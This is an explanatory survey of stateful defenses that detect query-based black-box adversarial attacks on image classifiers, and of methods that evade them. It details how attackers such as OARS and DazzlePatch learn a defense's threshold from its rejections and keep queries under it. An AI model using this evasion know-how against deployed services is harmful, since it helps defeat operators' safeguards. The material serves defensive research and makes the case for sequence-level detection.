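# Why sequence-level signals can catch black-box attackers that keep each query under a detection threshold

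## Black-box attacks and defenses that remember past queries

In a black-box attack, someone who can send inputs to a machine-learning model and read its answers, but cannot see its parameters or training data, tries to make it err. Any customer of an online image-recognition service has this kind of access. Because the attacker cannot see inside the model, a successful attack usually takes hundreds or thousands of queries (inputs sent to the model), most of them slight variations on a single image. Since 2019, researchers have used this pattern to build defenses that record past queries and reject a new one that looks too much like an old one. Most of these defenses measure how similar each query is to its closest match in the record and compare the result with a fixed threshold, so an attacker who works out the threshold can keep every query just under it. Researchers have since asked whether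 a score computed over the whole sequence of queries would still expose such an attacker.

### Adversarial examples and what the attacker can see

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model misclassifies it. For a classifier $f$ and an image $x$ with true label $y$, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023), define it as any image $x_{adv}$ with $f(x_{adv}) \neq y$ and $\|x_{adv} - x\| \leq \epsilon$. Without the limit $\epsilon$, the attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat. Researchers usually measure the change by the largest shift in any single pixel value (the $L_\infty$ norm) or by the Euclidean distance across all of them (the $L_2$ norm). A common choice for black-box attacks is $\epsilon = 0.05$ with pixel values scaled from 0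 to 1. Under the $L_\infty$ norm, this means no value can change by more than about 13 of the usual 255 brightness levels. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label and so needs fewer queries.

An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute its gradient, which gives how fast the output changes as each pixel changes. Following the gradient leads quickly to an adversarial example. A black-box attacker has to estimate the gradient by querying the model, and how hard that is depends on what the model returns. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, distinguish score-based attacks, which use the model's probability for every class, from decision-based attacks, which use only the predicted label. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*,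 ran targeted attacks on a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacks needed a median of 11,550 queries when the model returned all the probabilities, 49,624 when it returned only the top class and its probability, and 2.7 million when it returned only the top label.

An attacker can also build an adversarial example against their own model, without probing the hidden one, and hope that it fools the target too. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) concede in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* that a defense that monitors queries cannot catch this, and they leave it to other methods.

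### The three parts of a typical attack

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Query Provenance Analysis*, break the typical query-based attack into estimating the gradient, taking a step, and searching for the decision boundary. The attacker repeats these stages until the image is misclassified and within the perturbation limit.

For the gradient, the attacker makes many noisy copies of the current image and watches how the model's answers differ. The best-known recipe is NES, short for natural evolution strategies, which Ilyas and colleagues adapted to this purpose. Their algorithm computes

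$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(y \mid x+\sigma u_i) - P(y \mid x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

Here $x$ is the current image and $y$ is the class whose probability the attacker wants to change (the target class, in a targeted attack). $P(y \mid \cdot)$ is the probability that the model returns for that class. Each $u_i$ is a pattern of Gaussian noise the size of the image, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The attacker uses $n$ patterns, and each requires two queries, one with the noise added and one with it subtracted. The result $\hat g$ has one entry per pixel value.

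The formula works because the difference in brackets is close to $2\sigma$ times the slope of $P$ in the direction $u_i$. The sum therefore weights each noise pattern by that slope, and the average over many random patterns approaches the true gradient. The approximation holds only when $\sigma$ is small, so the copies have to stay close to $x$.

Ilyas and colleagues then move every pixel value up or down by the same small amount, according to the sign of $\hat g$ at that pixel. Finally, they clip the image so that no value differs from the original by more than $\epsilon$.

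If an attacker sees only labels and the current image lies deep inside one class, the noisy copies all get the same label and reveal nothing. They are informative only near the decision boundary, the surface at which the predicted label changes. HopSkipJump, the attack of Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, therefore starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and works back towards the original. It first queries an even blend of the two images to find which half of the line between them contains the label change, then repeatedly halves that section in the same way. For a 32-by-32 color image, the attack's stopping rule gives 18 queries, the last few of which are nearly identical images.

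At the boundary, the attack estimates the gradient's direction as $\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b}\phi(x+\delta u_b)\,u_b$. In this version, $B$ is the number of noisy copies, $u_b$ is a random direction, $\delta$ is a small distance, and $\phi$ is $+1$ if the copy is still misclassified and $-1$ otherwise. The batch starts at 100 copies and grows with the square root of the round number, so gradient estimation alone takes about 2,250 queries over ten rounds. The attack then tries a fairly long step, halving it until the resulting image is misclassified, and begins the next binary search.

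Some black-box attacks don't estimate a gradient. Boundary Attack, an older decision-based method, moves along the decision boundary by trial and error. SurFree tries random directions guided by the boundary's geometry, and Square, which uses the model's output probabilities, perturbs random square patches. These attacks also build each new query from the best image found so far.

### Why the queries pile up

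Li, Zhang and colleagues ran six attacks against undefended classifiers on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 images in ten classes. These are the average numbers of queries per adversarial example:

| Attack | Goal | Output it reads | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | targeted | probabilities | 707 | 14,324 |
| Square | untargeted | probabilities | 390 | 346 |
| HopSkipJump | targeted | label | 1,246 | 13,237 |
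| QEBA (a variant of HopSkipJump) | targeted | label | 2,620 | 15,425 |
| Boundary | untargeted | label | 605 | 6,468 |
| SurFree | untargeted | label | 167 | 645 |

Such counts are approximate and vary between studies. For NES on CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues report about 900 queries, whereas another team, whose defense is discussed below, needed 12,621. The count also depends on how large a perturbation is allowed. In untargeted attacks on ImageNet, Chen, Jordan and Wainwright reduced the median largest pixel change to 0.057 after 1,000 queries, just above the usual limit of 0.05, and to 0.017 after 5,000. Their targeted attacks were still at 0.091 after 20,000. Lee, Fang and Chang, in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026), still describe decision-based attacks as needing "often up to tens of thousands" of highly similar queries.

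An attack of 14,000 queries costs about $34 at the price Ilyas and colleagues quote for one commercial classifier, $2.40 per thousand queries. Detection is a bigger problem for the attacker than cost, because the queries are so similar to one another. Chen, Carlini and Wagner give two reasons for this similarity: each round changes the working image only a little, and the attacker has to sample many points around that image to learn anything. In their label-only version of NES, one gradient estimate takes four noise patterns with 50 queries around each, for a total of 200 images whose pixels typically differ by a fraction of a single brightness level.

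Ordinary users rarely send such similar queries. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues) measured the distance between consecutive queries in eight attacks on ImageNet and found that it was, on average, 20 to 380 times smaller than the distance between two randomly chosen ordinary images.

### The parts of a stateful defense

A stateful defense stores past queries and uses them to judge each new one. Feng and colleagues describe it as a pipeline in front of the classifier. A *feature extractor* turns the incoming query into a compact form, such as a short list of numbers or a set of hashes (fixed-length codes computed from the data). A *query store* holds the compact forms of earlier queries. A *similarity procedure* finds one or more stored entries nearest to the new one and computes a distance. If the distance is too small, the service takes an *action*, either rejecting the query or banning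 the account. Otherwise the classifier answers as usual. In either case, the new query goes into the store.

If $h$ is the feature extractor, $Q$ the store, $d$ a distance and $\tau$ the threshold, the simplest version of the rule is to act whenever

$$\min_{q \in Q} d\big(h(x), h(q)\big) < \tau$$

Feng and colleagues call such an event a collision. The operator picks $\tau$ by running ordinary images through the system and accepting a small rate of false alarms. According to *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023), the published designs differ mainly in the feature extractor. The scope of the store has also mattered a good deal.

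### Three designs

Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed the first stateful detector for adversarial examples. Their feature extractor is a small neural network that maps an image to 256 numbers. They trained it to place an image close to its rotated, shifted or brightened copies and at least a set margin away from unrelated images. For each new query, the detector computes the mean distance to the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same account. If the mean falls below a threshold, the service bans the account. They set the threshold so that streaming the whole training set through the detector in random order would flag 0.1% of the images.

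Using 50 neighbors is a compromise. With more neighbors, the threshold can be higher at the same false-alarm rate, so an attacker has to spread the queries further apart. But that gain levels off at around 50, and the detector cannot flag anything until it has that many queries to compare.

Li, Shan and colleagues objected that an attacker can evade per-account detection by opening a new account after each ban. In their example, the detector then stopped only 6 of 328 attack queries. The obvious remedy is to store all users' queries together, so that it doesn't matter which account sent them, but the 2019 detector was too slow for that. With a million stored queries, it took about 12 seconds to check one more.

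Blacklight, published in 2022, was their answer. It replaces the neural encoder with hashes, in four stages:

1. It adds a secret random pattern to the pixel values and rounds them coarsely, by default in steps of 50 brightness levels, so that most tiny perturbations vanish.
2. It lays the pixels out in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it (50 for ImageNet). A CIFAR-10 image yields 3,053 overlapping segments.
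3. It puts each segment through a one-way cryptographic hash and keeps the 50 numerically largest results as the image's fingerprint.
4. It looks up those 50 hashes in the global store and rejects the query if any one earlier fingerprint shares more than 25 of them.

The hashes behave like random numbers, so an outsider cannot predict which 50 segments will end up in the fingerprint. Two nearly identical images will still share most of their fingerprint segments. Lookup time stays roughly the same as the store grows. Li, Shan and colleagues measured 4 to 8 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 query with a million fingerprints on file. They chose to reject queries instead of banning accounts, partly because a false alarm then only denies an innocent user one answer.

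*PIHA* (Choi, Shin and Choi, 2023) keeps the global store and the rejections but uses a perceptual hash, a code meant to stay stable when a picture changes in ways people hardly notice. As Feng and colleagues describe it, PIHA smooths the image with a low-pass filter and converts it to a color format that separates brightness from hue. It then applies Local Binary Patterns, a texture measure that records whether the pixels around a point are brighter or darker than the point, and hashes the result block by block. A new query collides if its hash is close enough to the single nearest one in the store.

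The comparison changed along with the store. The 2019 detector averaged over 50 earlier queries, while Blacklight and PIHA use only the best match.

### Their record against attackers who do not adapt

Three measures recur in the experiments. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that produce a working adversarial example within the query budget, often 100,000 queries. The *false positive rate* is the share of ordinary queries that the defense wrongly flags. It has to be very low. Li, Shan and colleagues cite a load of 300 million images a day for Facebook's content moderation, and at that load a 0.1% rate would reject 300,000 images a day. *Time to detection* is the number of attack queries sent before the defense first flags the attack. Some papers add *detection coverage*, the share of an attack's queries that the defense flags.

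Chen, Carlini and Wagner ran unmodified attacks against their own detector on CIFAR-10, in the label-only setting. NES took 325,200 queries on average and set off 6,377 detections, while Boundary Attack took 14,720 and set off 288. Both rates are about one detection per 51 queries, which is roughly the maximum for a detector that needs 50 neighbors and starts afresh after each ban. Every attack eventually succeeded, but the attacker needed hundreds or thousands of accounts to produce one adversarial example.

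Blacklight's first results were much stronger. Li, Shan and colleagues tested it against eight attacks on four image sets, and it detected every attempt, usually after two to eight queries, with a false positive rate below 0.1%. Detecting Boundary Attack took 18 to 42 queries. Even when the attacker kept querying after each rejection, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

Feng and colleagues later repeated the test with six unmodified attacks before trying adaptive ones, which did get through. Against Blacklight, the unmodified attacks again had a 0% success rate on all three image sets. PIHA stopped most of them as well, but NES succeeded in 14% of attempts on ImageNet and 39% on a set of celebrity faces. Square succeeded in 23% to 29% of attempts, typically after about three queries, which gives this kind of defense very few earlier queries to compare. Each trial ended at the first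 collision, which is easier on the defense than letting the attacker continue. This stopping rule also makes the NES result more worrying for PIHA, because the successful runs on ImageNet averaged more than 9,000 queries without a single collision.

Li, Zhang and colleagues compared both systems with a defense of their own and found less consistent results. Averaged over six attacks and four image sets (three for PIHA), both systems raised their first alarm after about five queries. But Blacklight flagged 71% of attack queries and PIHA 77%, and the shortfall came mostly from two attacks. On ImageNet, Blacklight caught 3% of Boundary Attack's queries and 5% of SurFree's, while its designers had reported 95% and 98%. The designers had run these attacks with a target label, and SurFree then needed 8,783 queries on an undefended model instead of 645. It is unclear whether this difference explains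 so large a gap. A quick first alarm is enough for a defense that bans accounts, provided that accounts are hard to replace. The share of queries flagged matters more for a defense that only rejects queries, because the attacker keeps every answer the defense lets through.

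## How attackers stay under a per-query threshold, and why tightening it does not stop them

If a defense rejects queries for being too similar, the attacker can try sending less similar ones. But the attack depends on similarity, so the queries must be far enough apart to pass and close enough together to be informative. Early attempts to find such queries mostly failed. In 2023, a method found them for both Blacklight and PIHA by using the defense's own rejections.

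### Query blinding

Chen, Carlini and Wagner published the first attempt at such evasion, query blinding, alongside their own detector. The attacker wants to know $f(x)$ without sending $x$. A *blinding function* randomly transforms $x$ into a different image $x'$ for each query, and a *revealing function* estimates $f(x)$ from the model's output for $x'$. The simplest transformations are small rotations, shifts, zooms and changes of brightness. A good classifier should give nearly the same output for a slightly rotated picture of a dog as for an upright one, so the attacker uses the output for $x'$ as the estimate of $f(x)$.

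They tried eight such transformations with NES on CIFAR-10. Changing the brightness worked best: 55% of attempts succeeded, with an average of 264 detections per adversarial example, compared with 6,377 for the unmodified attack. (Some of that drop occurred because the blinded version also sent 2 queries around each noise pattern instead of 50.) Rotation succeeded in 7% of attempts and Gaussian noise in none. Stronger brightness changes lowered the success rate to 43% and raised detections to 481, because the gradient estimates became less precise and the attack needed more queries, each of which could trigger the detector. Under these transformations, Boundary Attack's success rate fell from 100% to 2%, because it sets its step size from the local shape of the decision boundary, which the disguised answers misrepresent.

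The attacker in these tests also chose from the same eight transformations that Chen, Carlini and Wagner had used to train their encoder. Their most effective disguise was one the encoder had not seen, a neural network trained to produce versions of an image that differ widely in pixel values but keep the same label. With it, NES succeeded in 76% of attempts and triggered 97 detections per success, so the attacker would still have 97 accounts banned for each success.

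Feng and colleagues later tried blinding against Blacklight and PIHA, rotating each query by up to 10 degrees and shifting and zooming it by up to 10%. Five of the six attacks succeeded in at most 2% of attempts. The sixth, Square, succeeded in 35% of attempts in one setting, but its successes came after about two queries, so they resulted more from lucky early guesses than from evasion.

Blinding fails for much the same reason in all these cases. NES relies on tiny differences between the answers to neighboring images. A random rotation also changes the answer, by an amount unrelated to the noise pattern being tested, and a rotation large enough to hide the query swamps the difference the attacker is trying to measure. Feng and colleagues found that in the failed attacks, the disguised queries often passed but the attack moved in no consistent direction.

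Results like these made the newer defenses look secure. Li, Shan and colleagues described Blacklight as "highly robust against a variety of adaptive countermeasures". They also tested it against an idealized attacker who gets the exact gradient at every step, and so needs no noisy copies, but does not know the defense's threshold. Blacklight caught every such attack modeled on Carlini-Wagner and 81% of those modeled on projected gradient descent, two standard attacks for someone with full access to a model.

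### Learning the threshold from rejections

The defense rejects a query that is too close to an earlier one and answers any other. Each query therefore gives the attacker one bit of information about the similarity rule, whatever the classifier's answer.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner had noticed this leak in their own system, where the attacker learns whether an account has been banned. They calculated that a careful attacker could extract about 5.6 bits per banned account, using roughly 68 queries on each. They considered this too slow to matter, because copying the encoder would take tens or hundreds of thousands of examples and so thousands of fake accounts. To reduce the leak, they proposed delaying each ban until the account's query count reached the next power of two.

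Their estimate assumed that the defense bans accounts and that the attacker has to copy the encoder. Both assumptions later stopped holding. Blacklight and PIHA reject queries instead of banning accounts, so an attacker can use a query to learn each bit without losing an account. Feng and colleagues saw that the attacker only needs to know how much to alter an image for most queries to pass. That amount is a single number for each part of the attack, and binary search finds it quickly.

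The strategy is called Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling, or OARS. The oracle is the defense, which the attacker can query to learn whether an input is accepted or rejected. Rejection sampling is a standard statistical technique for drawing from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. It draws from an easier distribution and discards every draw that fails a test. In OARS, the hard distribution consists of the queries most similar to the current image that the defense will still accept, and the defense performs the test.

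The strategy has two stages. In the first, which Feng and colleagues call *adapt*, the attacker sends small batches of queries with different amounts of noise and measures what share of each batch the defense rejects. More noise generally means fewer rejections, so the attacker can find the smallest amount that usually passes. Using the smallest amount keeps the copies close, which makes the gradient estimate more accurate. In the second stage, *resample*, the attacker runs the attack with that amount of noise and replaces the queries that still collide by chance with new random draws.

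The same idea applies to the other parts of an attack. The attacker looks for the smallest step that goes undetected, and stops the binary search for the decision boundary before successive images get too close together. The Square attack has no gradient to estimate, so the attacker changes several patches at once instead of one. The attacker doesn't need to know which defense is in place to do any of this.

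Chen, Carlini and Wagner came close to this in 2019. Their blinding attacks discarded any query too similar to one the attacker had already sent, but measured similarity by pixel distance, which was only a guess at the defender's measure. With OARS, the attacker uses the defender's actual measure without seeing it.

### Results against four defenses

Feng and colleagues applied OARS to the six attacks described earlier and tested the resulting attacks against Blacklight, PIHA, the 2019 detector and a similar system for classifying malware. Each combination of attack and defense used 100 samples and a budget of 100,000 queries. The defenses stayed active throughout, and the query counts include the queries used for the search.

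One feature of the design makes the headline comparison look more dramatic than it should: OARS continued after rejections, whereas the unmodified and blinded attacks had to stop at the first. Feng and colleagues therefore also tested a version that redraws rejected queries without first adjusting the noise. These are the success rates against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, with query counts averaged over successful attempts:

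| Attack | Unmodified | Blinded | Redrawing only | Full OARS | Queries with OARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 1,540 |
| Square | 0% | 33% | 0% | 93% | 218 |
| HopSkipJump | 0% | 0% | 0% | 82% | 1,615 |
| QEBA | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% | 1,294 |
| SurFree | 0% | 1% | 79% | 81% | 145 |
| Boundary | 0% | 0% | 7% | 98% | 3,302 |

For the three attacks that estimate gradients (NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA), persistence alone achieved nothing, so the gain came from finding the right amount of noise. SurFree loses little when the defense blocks one of its random directions, so redrawing the direction was nearly enough by itself. Repeating the experiment with 1,000 images gave success rates within four percentage points of those in the table.

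ImageNet was harder for some attacks. Against Blacklight, NES succeeded every time, using about 10,500 queries, and SurFree succeeded in 93% of attempts, but HopSkipJump and QEBA succeeded in only 50% and Boundary in 38%. Against PIHA, success rates ranged from 46% for Boundary to 100% for SurFree. But an attacker can choose whichever attack works best, and on each of the three image sets, at least one attack succeeded at least 99% of the time against each defense.

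Feng and colleagues beat the 2019 detector without OARS by running unmodified attacks and moving to a new account after each ban. On CIFAR-10, Square needed 2 accounts on average, SurFree 3 and HopSkipJump 21, with success rates of 98% to 100%. The older label-only attacks had needed hundreds or thousands. Square finished in about 67 queries, not many more than the 50 neighbors the detector compares.

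The extra cost to the attacker is small. Commercial services charge about $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries. On CIFAR-10, the roughly 640 queries that Blacklight adds to a NES attack cost less than a dollar. In the most expensive case, a targeted HopSkipJump attack on ImageNet, the defense added about $18 to the attacker's cost. The attacker also has to tune the search once for each kind of data, which took Feng and colleagues about 1,000 queries.

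### Retuning the defense

Blacklight's default threshold is a distance of 0.5 between fingerprints, on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising it to 0.7 means that about 15 shared hashes count as a collision instead of about 25, so the defense rejects more queries of every kind. When Feng and colleagues tested this change on about a million images from the collection that CIFAR-10 comes from, the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. At Facebook's volume, that would mean about 2.1 million more wrongly rejected images a day. All six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time.

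The attacks survived because the attacker repeats the search whenever the threshold changes. When Feng and colleagues plotted the distances between attack queries at thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, the whole distribution shifted toward larger distances with each increase. They concluded that raising the threshold would harm ordinary users before it forced the attacker to send queries too dissimilar to be useful. Lee and colleagues likewise argue in their 2026 paper that a defense relying on similarity alone can counter OARS only by rejecting much less similar queries, which would produce more false positives.

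Changing how Blacklight computes its fingerprints did not help either. Feng and colleagues tried coarser and finer rounding of the pixel values, and shorter and longer segments, each time resetting the threshold to keep false positives at 0.2%. Every attack still succeeded 80% to 100% of the time against every variant. When they replaced the fingerprints with established perceptual hashes, NES with OARS succeeded 99% of the time against PHash and 96% against Facebook's PDQ.

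A defender can also run two defenses at once and reject any query that either one rejects. To the attacker, the pair behaves like a single defense with a somewhat stricter rule. Against Blacklight and PIHA together on CIFAR-10, OARS succeeded in 63% to 95% of attempts, depending on the attack. For five of the six attacks, the pair did better than the better single defense, but only by one to nine percentage points. The pair also produces every false positive that either defense would produce alone.

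All these changes leave the rejections visible. A service could hide them by answering suspicious queries with random labels or noisy probabilities, so that the attacker cannot tell which queries collided. Feng and colleagues did not test this, but they give two reasons to doubt it would work. An attacker can work out which answers are random by studying their distribution. And if the second copy of an unaltered image gets a random label, the attacker has a misclassification without perturbing the image. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Luo and Guo, 2026) examines related defenses that distort the probabilities a model returns. It reports that adaptive attacks can bypass even the best earlier defense that can be added to an existing model, and it proposes a replacement. Delayed bans, which Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed, would cut the leak only from about 5.6 bits per account to 4.4, and might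 halve the number of accounts that an ordinary attack needs.

### The trade-off between detection and false positives

These experiments do not show whether the failures are specific to Blacklight and PIHA or would affect any defense that compares queries by similarity. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues address this question by deriving upper limits on the detection rate for a given false positive rate.

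They begin with a simplified model. The feature extractor rounds each pixel value to the nearest whole number, and the defense flags a query only if it rounds to exactly the same values as an earlier one. Each natural image comes from its own Gaussian cloud, centered on a different point $p$ with whole-number coordinates. This arrangement favors the defender, because ordinary images are well spread out and seldom collide. The attacker takes a natural image $x$ and adds Gaussian noise $\delta$ with standard deviation $\beta$ to each of its $d$ pixel values. The detection rate $\alpha^{det}$ is the chance that the noisy copy rounds to the same values as $x$. The false positive rate $\alpha^{fp}$ is the chance that a natural image strays outside the cell around its own center. Then

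$$\alpha^{det} \le 1 - P\big(\|\delta\|_\infty > 0.5\big)\,(1-\alpha^{fp})$$

The noisy copy escapes detection whenever the original stays in its cell and the noise pushes the copy out. The noise is least likely to push it out when the original is at the center of the cell, but even then the copy leaves if any pixel value changes by more than 0.5. The trade-off is that lowering the false positive rate makes the right-hand side smaller. Increasing the noise also makes it smaller.

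The probability in this formula equals $1-(2\Phi(0.5/\beta)-1)^d$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Hooda and colleagues instead use $(2-2\Phi(0.5/\beta))^d$, which is the chance that *every* pixel value moves that far. Their bound is true, but for an image with thousands of pixel values it is so loose that it rules out almost nothing. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the exact expression limits the detection rate to 99.8% when $\beta$ is a tenth of the cell width and about 7% when $\beta$ is 0.15 of it, if false positives are negligible.

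The second result covers a much broader class of feature extractors. It assumes that an extractor $H$ roughly preserves distances, so that for any two images

$$K_L\|x_1-x_2\| \le \|H(x_1)-H(x_2)\| \le K_U\|x_1-x_2\|$$

for some constants $K_L$ and $K_U$. The defense flags a query whose features lie within $\tau$ of an earlier query's. Let $M$ be the average distance between two natural images. The noise in a flagged copy can be no longer than $\tau/K_L$. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a positive quantity can exceed a given multiple of its average, means that $\tau$ can be at most $K_U M/(1-\alpha^{fp})$. Together these give

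$$\alpha^{det} \le P\left(\|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L}\cdot\frac{M}{1-\alpha^{fp}}\right)$$

The theorem shows which quantities matter, but it does not limit a real defense by much. The noise has a typical length of $\beta\sqrt d$, so the bound stays close to 1 until the noise is about as long as the distance between two unrelated photographs. Raising the false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9% changes the right-hand limit by only 0.7%. The theorem also defines a false positive as a match between one pair of natural images, whereas a real service compares each query with millions of others. Hooda and colleagues acknowledge that the hashes in Blacklight and PIHA jump from one value to another and do not preserve distances as the theorem requires.

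The measurements by Hooda and colleagues are better evidence. They estimated false positive rates on samples of up to a million images and detection rates on noisy copies of 100 images, while varying the threshold. For both Blacklight and PIHA, catching more attack queries always meant flagging more ordinary images, and larger noise made this trade-off worse. On ImageNet, both did poorly once the noise level $\beta$ passed 0.01, which is two or three brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. PIHA did better than Blacklight, which Hooda and colleagues attribute to a larger ratio $K_U/K_L$. That explanation is tentative because a larger ratio only raises the upper limit on detection, and they compared just two defenses.

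More noise also hurts the attacker. Hooda and colleagues estimated gradients with different values of $\beta$ and found that following the noisier estimates increased the classifier's error less. (Their theorem on this point does not hold as stated for very small $\beta$, where the unscaled estimate shrinks to zero instead of approaching the true gradient.) A nearest-match defense can therefore work if any noise large enough to pass is too large to give the attacker useful estimates. OARS showed that Blacklight and PIHA leave a range of noise that passes and is still useful. To close that range, a defender needs a feature extractor that keeps noisy copies of an image close together without doing the same to different ordinary images.

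### Evidence from 2026

AdvQDet, a newer defense that Wang, Chen and colleagues published in 2024, comes much closer to this than Blacklight or PIHA. It uses the image encoder from CLIP, a large model that represents images by their content, fine-tuned to give an image and its adversarially perturbed copies nearly the same representation. It still relies on the nearest match, flagging a query if its similarity to any stored query exceeds a threshold. It then returns the prediction stored for the closest match.

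Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, confirmed that AdvQDet stops OARS. They ran the OARS version of Square on 200 ImageNet images with 700 queries each. None of the attacks succeeded, and AdvQDet flagged 99.57% of the queries. OARS depends on finding a change to the image that usually passes, but only the first three queries per image got through, and it used those up searching without finding one. Four restarts made no difference. The query limit was much smaller than the 100,000 that Feng and colleagues allowed, but the same attack had needed only about 200 queries against Blacklight.

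This protection produces many false positives when different classes look alike. Ali and colleagues counted how often an image matched one from a different class. On German traffic signs, at a similarity threshold of 0.90, AdvQDet flagged 91% of signs for a 30 km/h limit and 16% of stop signs. Raising the threshold to 0.95 reduced these rates to 32% and 0.5%, but AdvQDet still flagged 73% of signs for an 80 km/h limit. Ali and colleagues also found rates between 6% (lemons) and 58% (great white sharks) in a few ImageNet classes, and 97% for images of one type of skin cancer. Because AdvQDet returns the stored prediction, a false match can give an innocent user the wrong label for their image. Retraining on these images might reduce the problem.

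Ali and colleagues then built an attack for AdvQDet, which they call DazzlePatch. Only the final adversarial example has to resemble the original, so the attacker places the central part of the image inside a different photograph for each query and perturbs only the center. This makes successive queries look unrelated. The attacker restores the original border at the end, which can undo the misclassification, so the attack continues past the first misclassified query until the model assigns higher confidence to the wrong label. Borders of random noise did not work, apparently because the encoder ignores patterns without recognizable content.

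The table compares DazzlePatch with a version of Square that changes many patches at once. Success rates are cumulative, because each new run covers only the images that earlier runs failed on. The later runs also allowed a larger perturbation.

| Runs completed | Perturbation limit | Square | DazzlePatch | DazzlePatch with random cropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 14% | 21% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.05 | 24.5% | 39% | 21.5% |
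| 16 | 0.07 | 31% | 54% | 35% |
| 22 | 0.09 | 49% | 75.5% | 49% |

AdvQDet flagged 99.71% of Square's queries, so the successes in the Square column must come from the very few that got through, and each restart gives the attack a few more chances. Some of DazzlePatch's successes probably come about the same way. At the usual perturbation limit of 0.05, the disguise adds 7 percentage points to the success rate in a single run and 14.5 after ten. The highest figure, 75.5%, also depends on nearly doubling the perturbation.

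As a countermeasure, random cropping cuts off a random part of each query's edge and enlarges the rest, which removes some of the misleading border. It brought DazzlePatch down to about the level of Square. When Ali and colleagues gave the attacker 5,000 queries per run and adjusted the attack, success in a single run rose from 11% to 17%.

Blacklight is vulnerable to attacks that hardly need to probe it. Lee and colleagues point out that small distortions reduce the number of matching segments in two images, so the 50 segments in each fingerprint are more likely to include no matches. When they added such distortions to Boundary Attack, it evaded Blacklight and produced adversarial examples with small perturbations.

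Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, reduced the number of queries instead. Their attack uses only the model's output labels. It computes its first perturbation from the image's frequency content, which requires no queries and tends to start the attack near the decision boundary. They allowed 100 queries per image against Blacklight and counted an attempt as a failure if it triggered any alarm. With random noise added to each query, two versions of the attack succeeded on 41% and 43% of images, and Blacklight detected none of the attempts. Without the noise, Blacklight detected 77% to 78% of attempts and success fell to between 22% and 25%. Blacklight detected six competing attacks 95% to 100% of the time, typically within about ten queries.

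DazzlePatch is much easier to detect. In its first run, AdvQDet flagged about 41% of the queries, more than 280 of the 700 sent for each image. The attack made progress because the service kept answering the queries that weren't flagged. The restarts also assume that the service has cleared its record of earlier queries, or that the attacker is willing to wait until it does. A defense with limited storage must eventually clear that record.

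## What a sequence-level signal is, and why weak evidence adds up

The attacks described so far succeed because the defense judges each query separately. Once a query passes, its score no longer counts, so an attacker can send a thousand slightly suspicious queries without the suspicion building up. A sequence-level signal is a score that accumulates this suspicion across queries.

### One score for many queries

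Let $r_t$ be the similarity between query number $t$ and its closest match in the store, with higher values meaning more alike. Blacklight and PIHA reject query $t$ if $r_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Over a run of $n$ queries, they raise an alarm only if

$$\max_{1\le t\le n} r_t > \tau$$

This rule uses the history, because each $r_t$ depends on earlier queries, but it compares only one score at a time with $\tau$. If every score stays below $\tau$, the rule never raises an alarm, however long the run.

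A sequence-level signal combines evidence from several queries before comparing it with a limit. The simplest example is a sum, which raises an alarm if

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t > c$$

If every query in a run passes the per-query check, the maximum can never flag the run, but the sum can if the run is long enough. Li, Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between "individual features" and features of the query sequence, and they attribute the success of OARS to older defenses relying on individual features.

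The signal can be any function $T(x_1,\dots,x_n;\,y_1,\dots,y_n)$ of the queries, their order and the model's answers, as long as it depends on several queries jointly. It does not have to involve similarity.

The operator also has to decide which queries form one run. An account is the obvious unit, but attackers can open new accounts. Pooling everyone's queries avoids that problem, but the attack then makes up a tiny share of the total. Some designs therefore start by grouping similar queries, regardless of who sent them.

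### A scale of designs

Published defenses range from rules that compare a query only with its nearest match to statistics that ignore similarity between images. Others average over several neighbors, 50 in the 2019 detector and 11 in the malware defense that Feng and colleagues also broke. Li, Zhang and colleagues add up similarities across a group of linked queries.

The other two designs track how a run develops. In *Mind the Gap*, Park, McLaughlin and Alouani (2025) measure the angle between each change to the image and the next, then classify the distribution of those angles. Lee and colleagues test whether the model's successive outputs are correlated.

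| Signal | What enters one decision | Design | Can it flag a run that passes every nearest-match check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the nearest match | the new query and one earlier query | Blacklight, PIHA | No |
| Mean distance to the nearest neighbors | the new query and 11 or 50 earlier ones | 2019 detector, malware defense | Sometimes |
| Sum of similarities | every query in a linked group | Li, Zhang and colleagues | Yes |
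| Distribution of successive changes | the last 256 angles | Park and colleagues | Yes |
| Serial correlation of outputs | the answers to at least 15 similar queries | Lee and colleagues | Yes, if the queries are similar enough to group |

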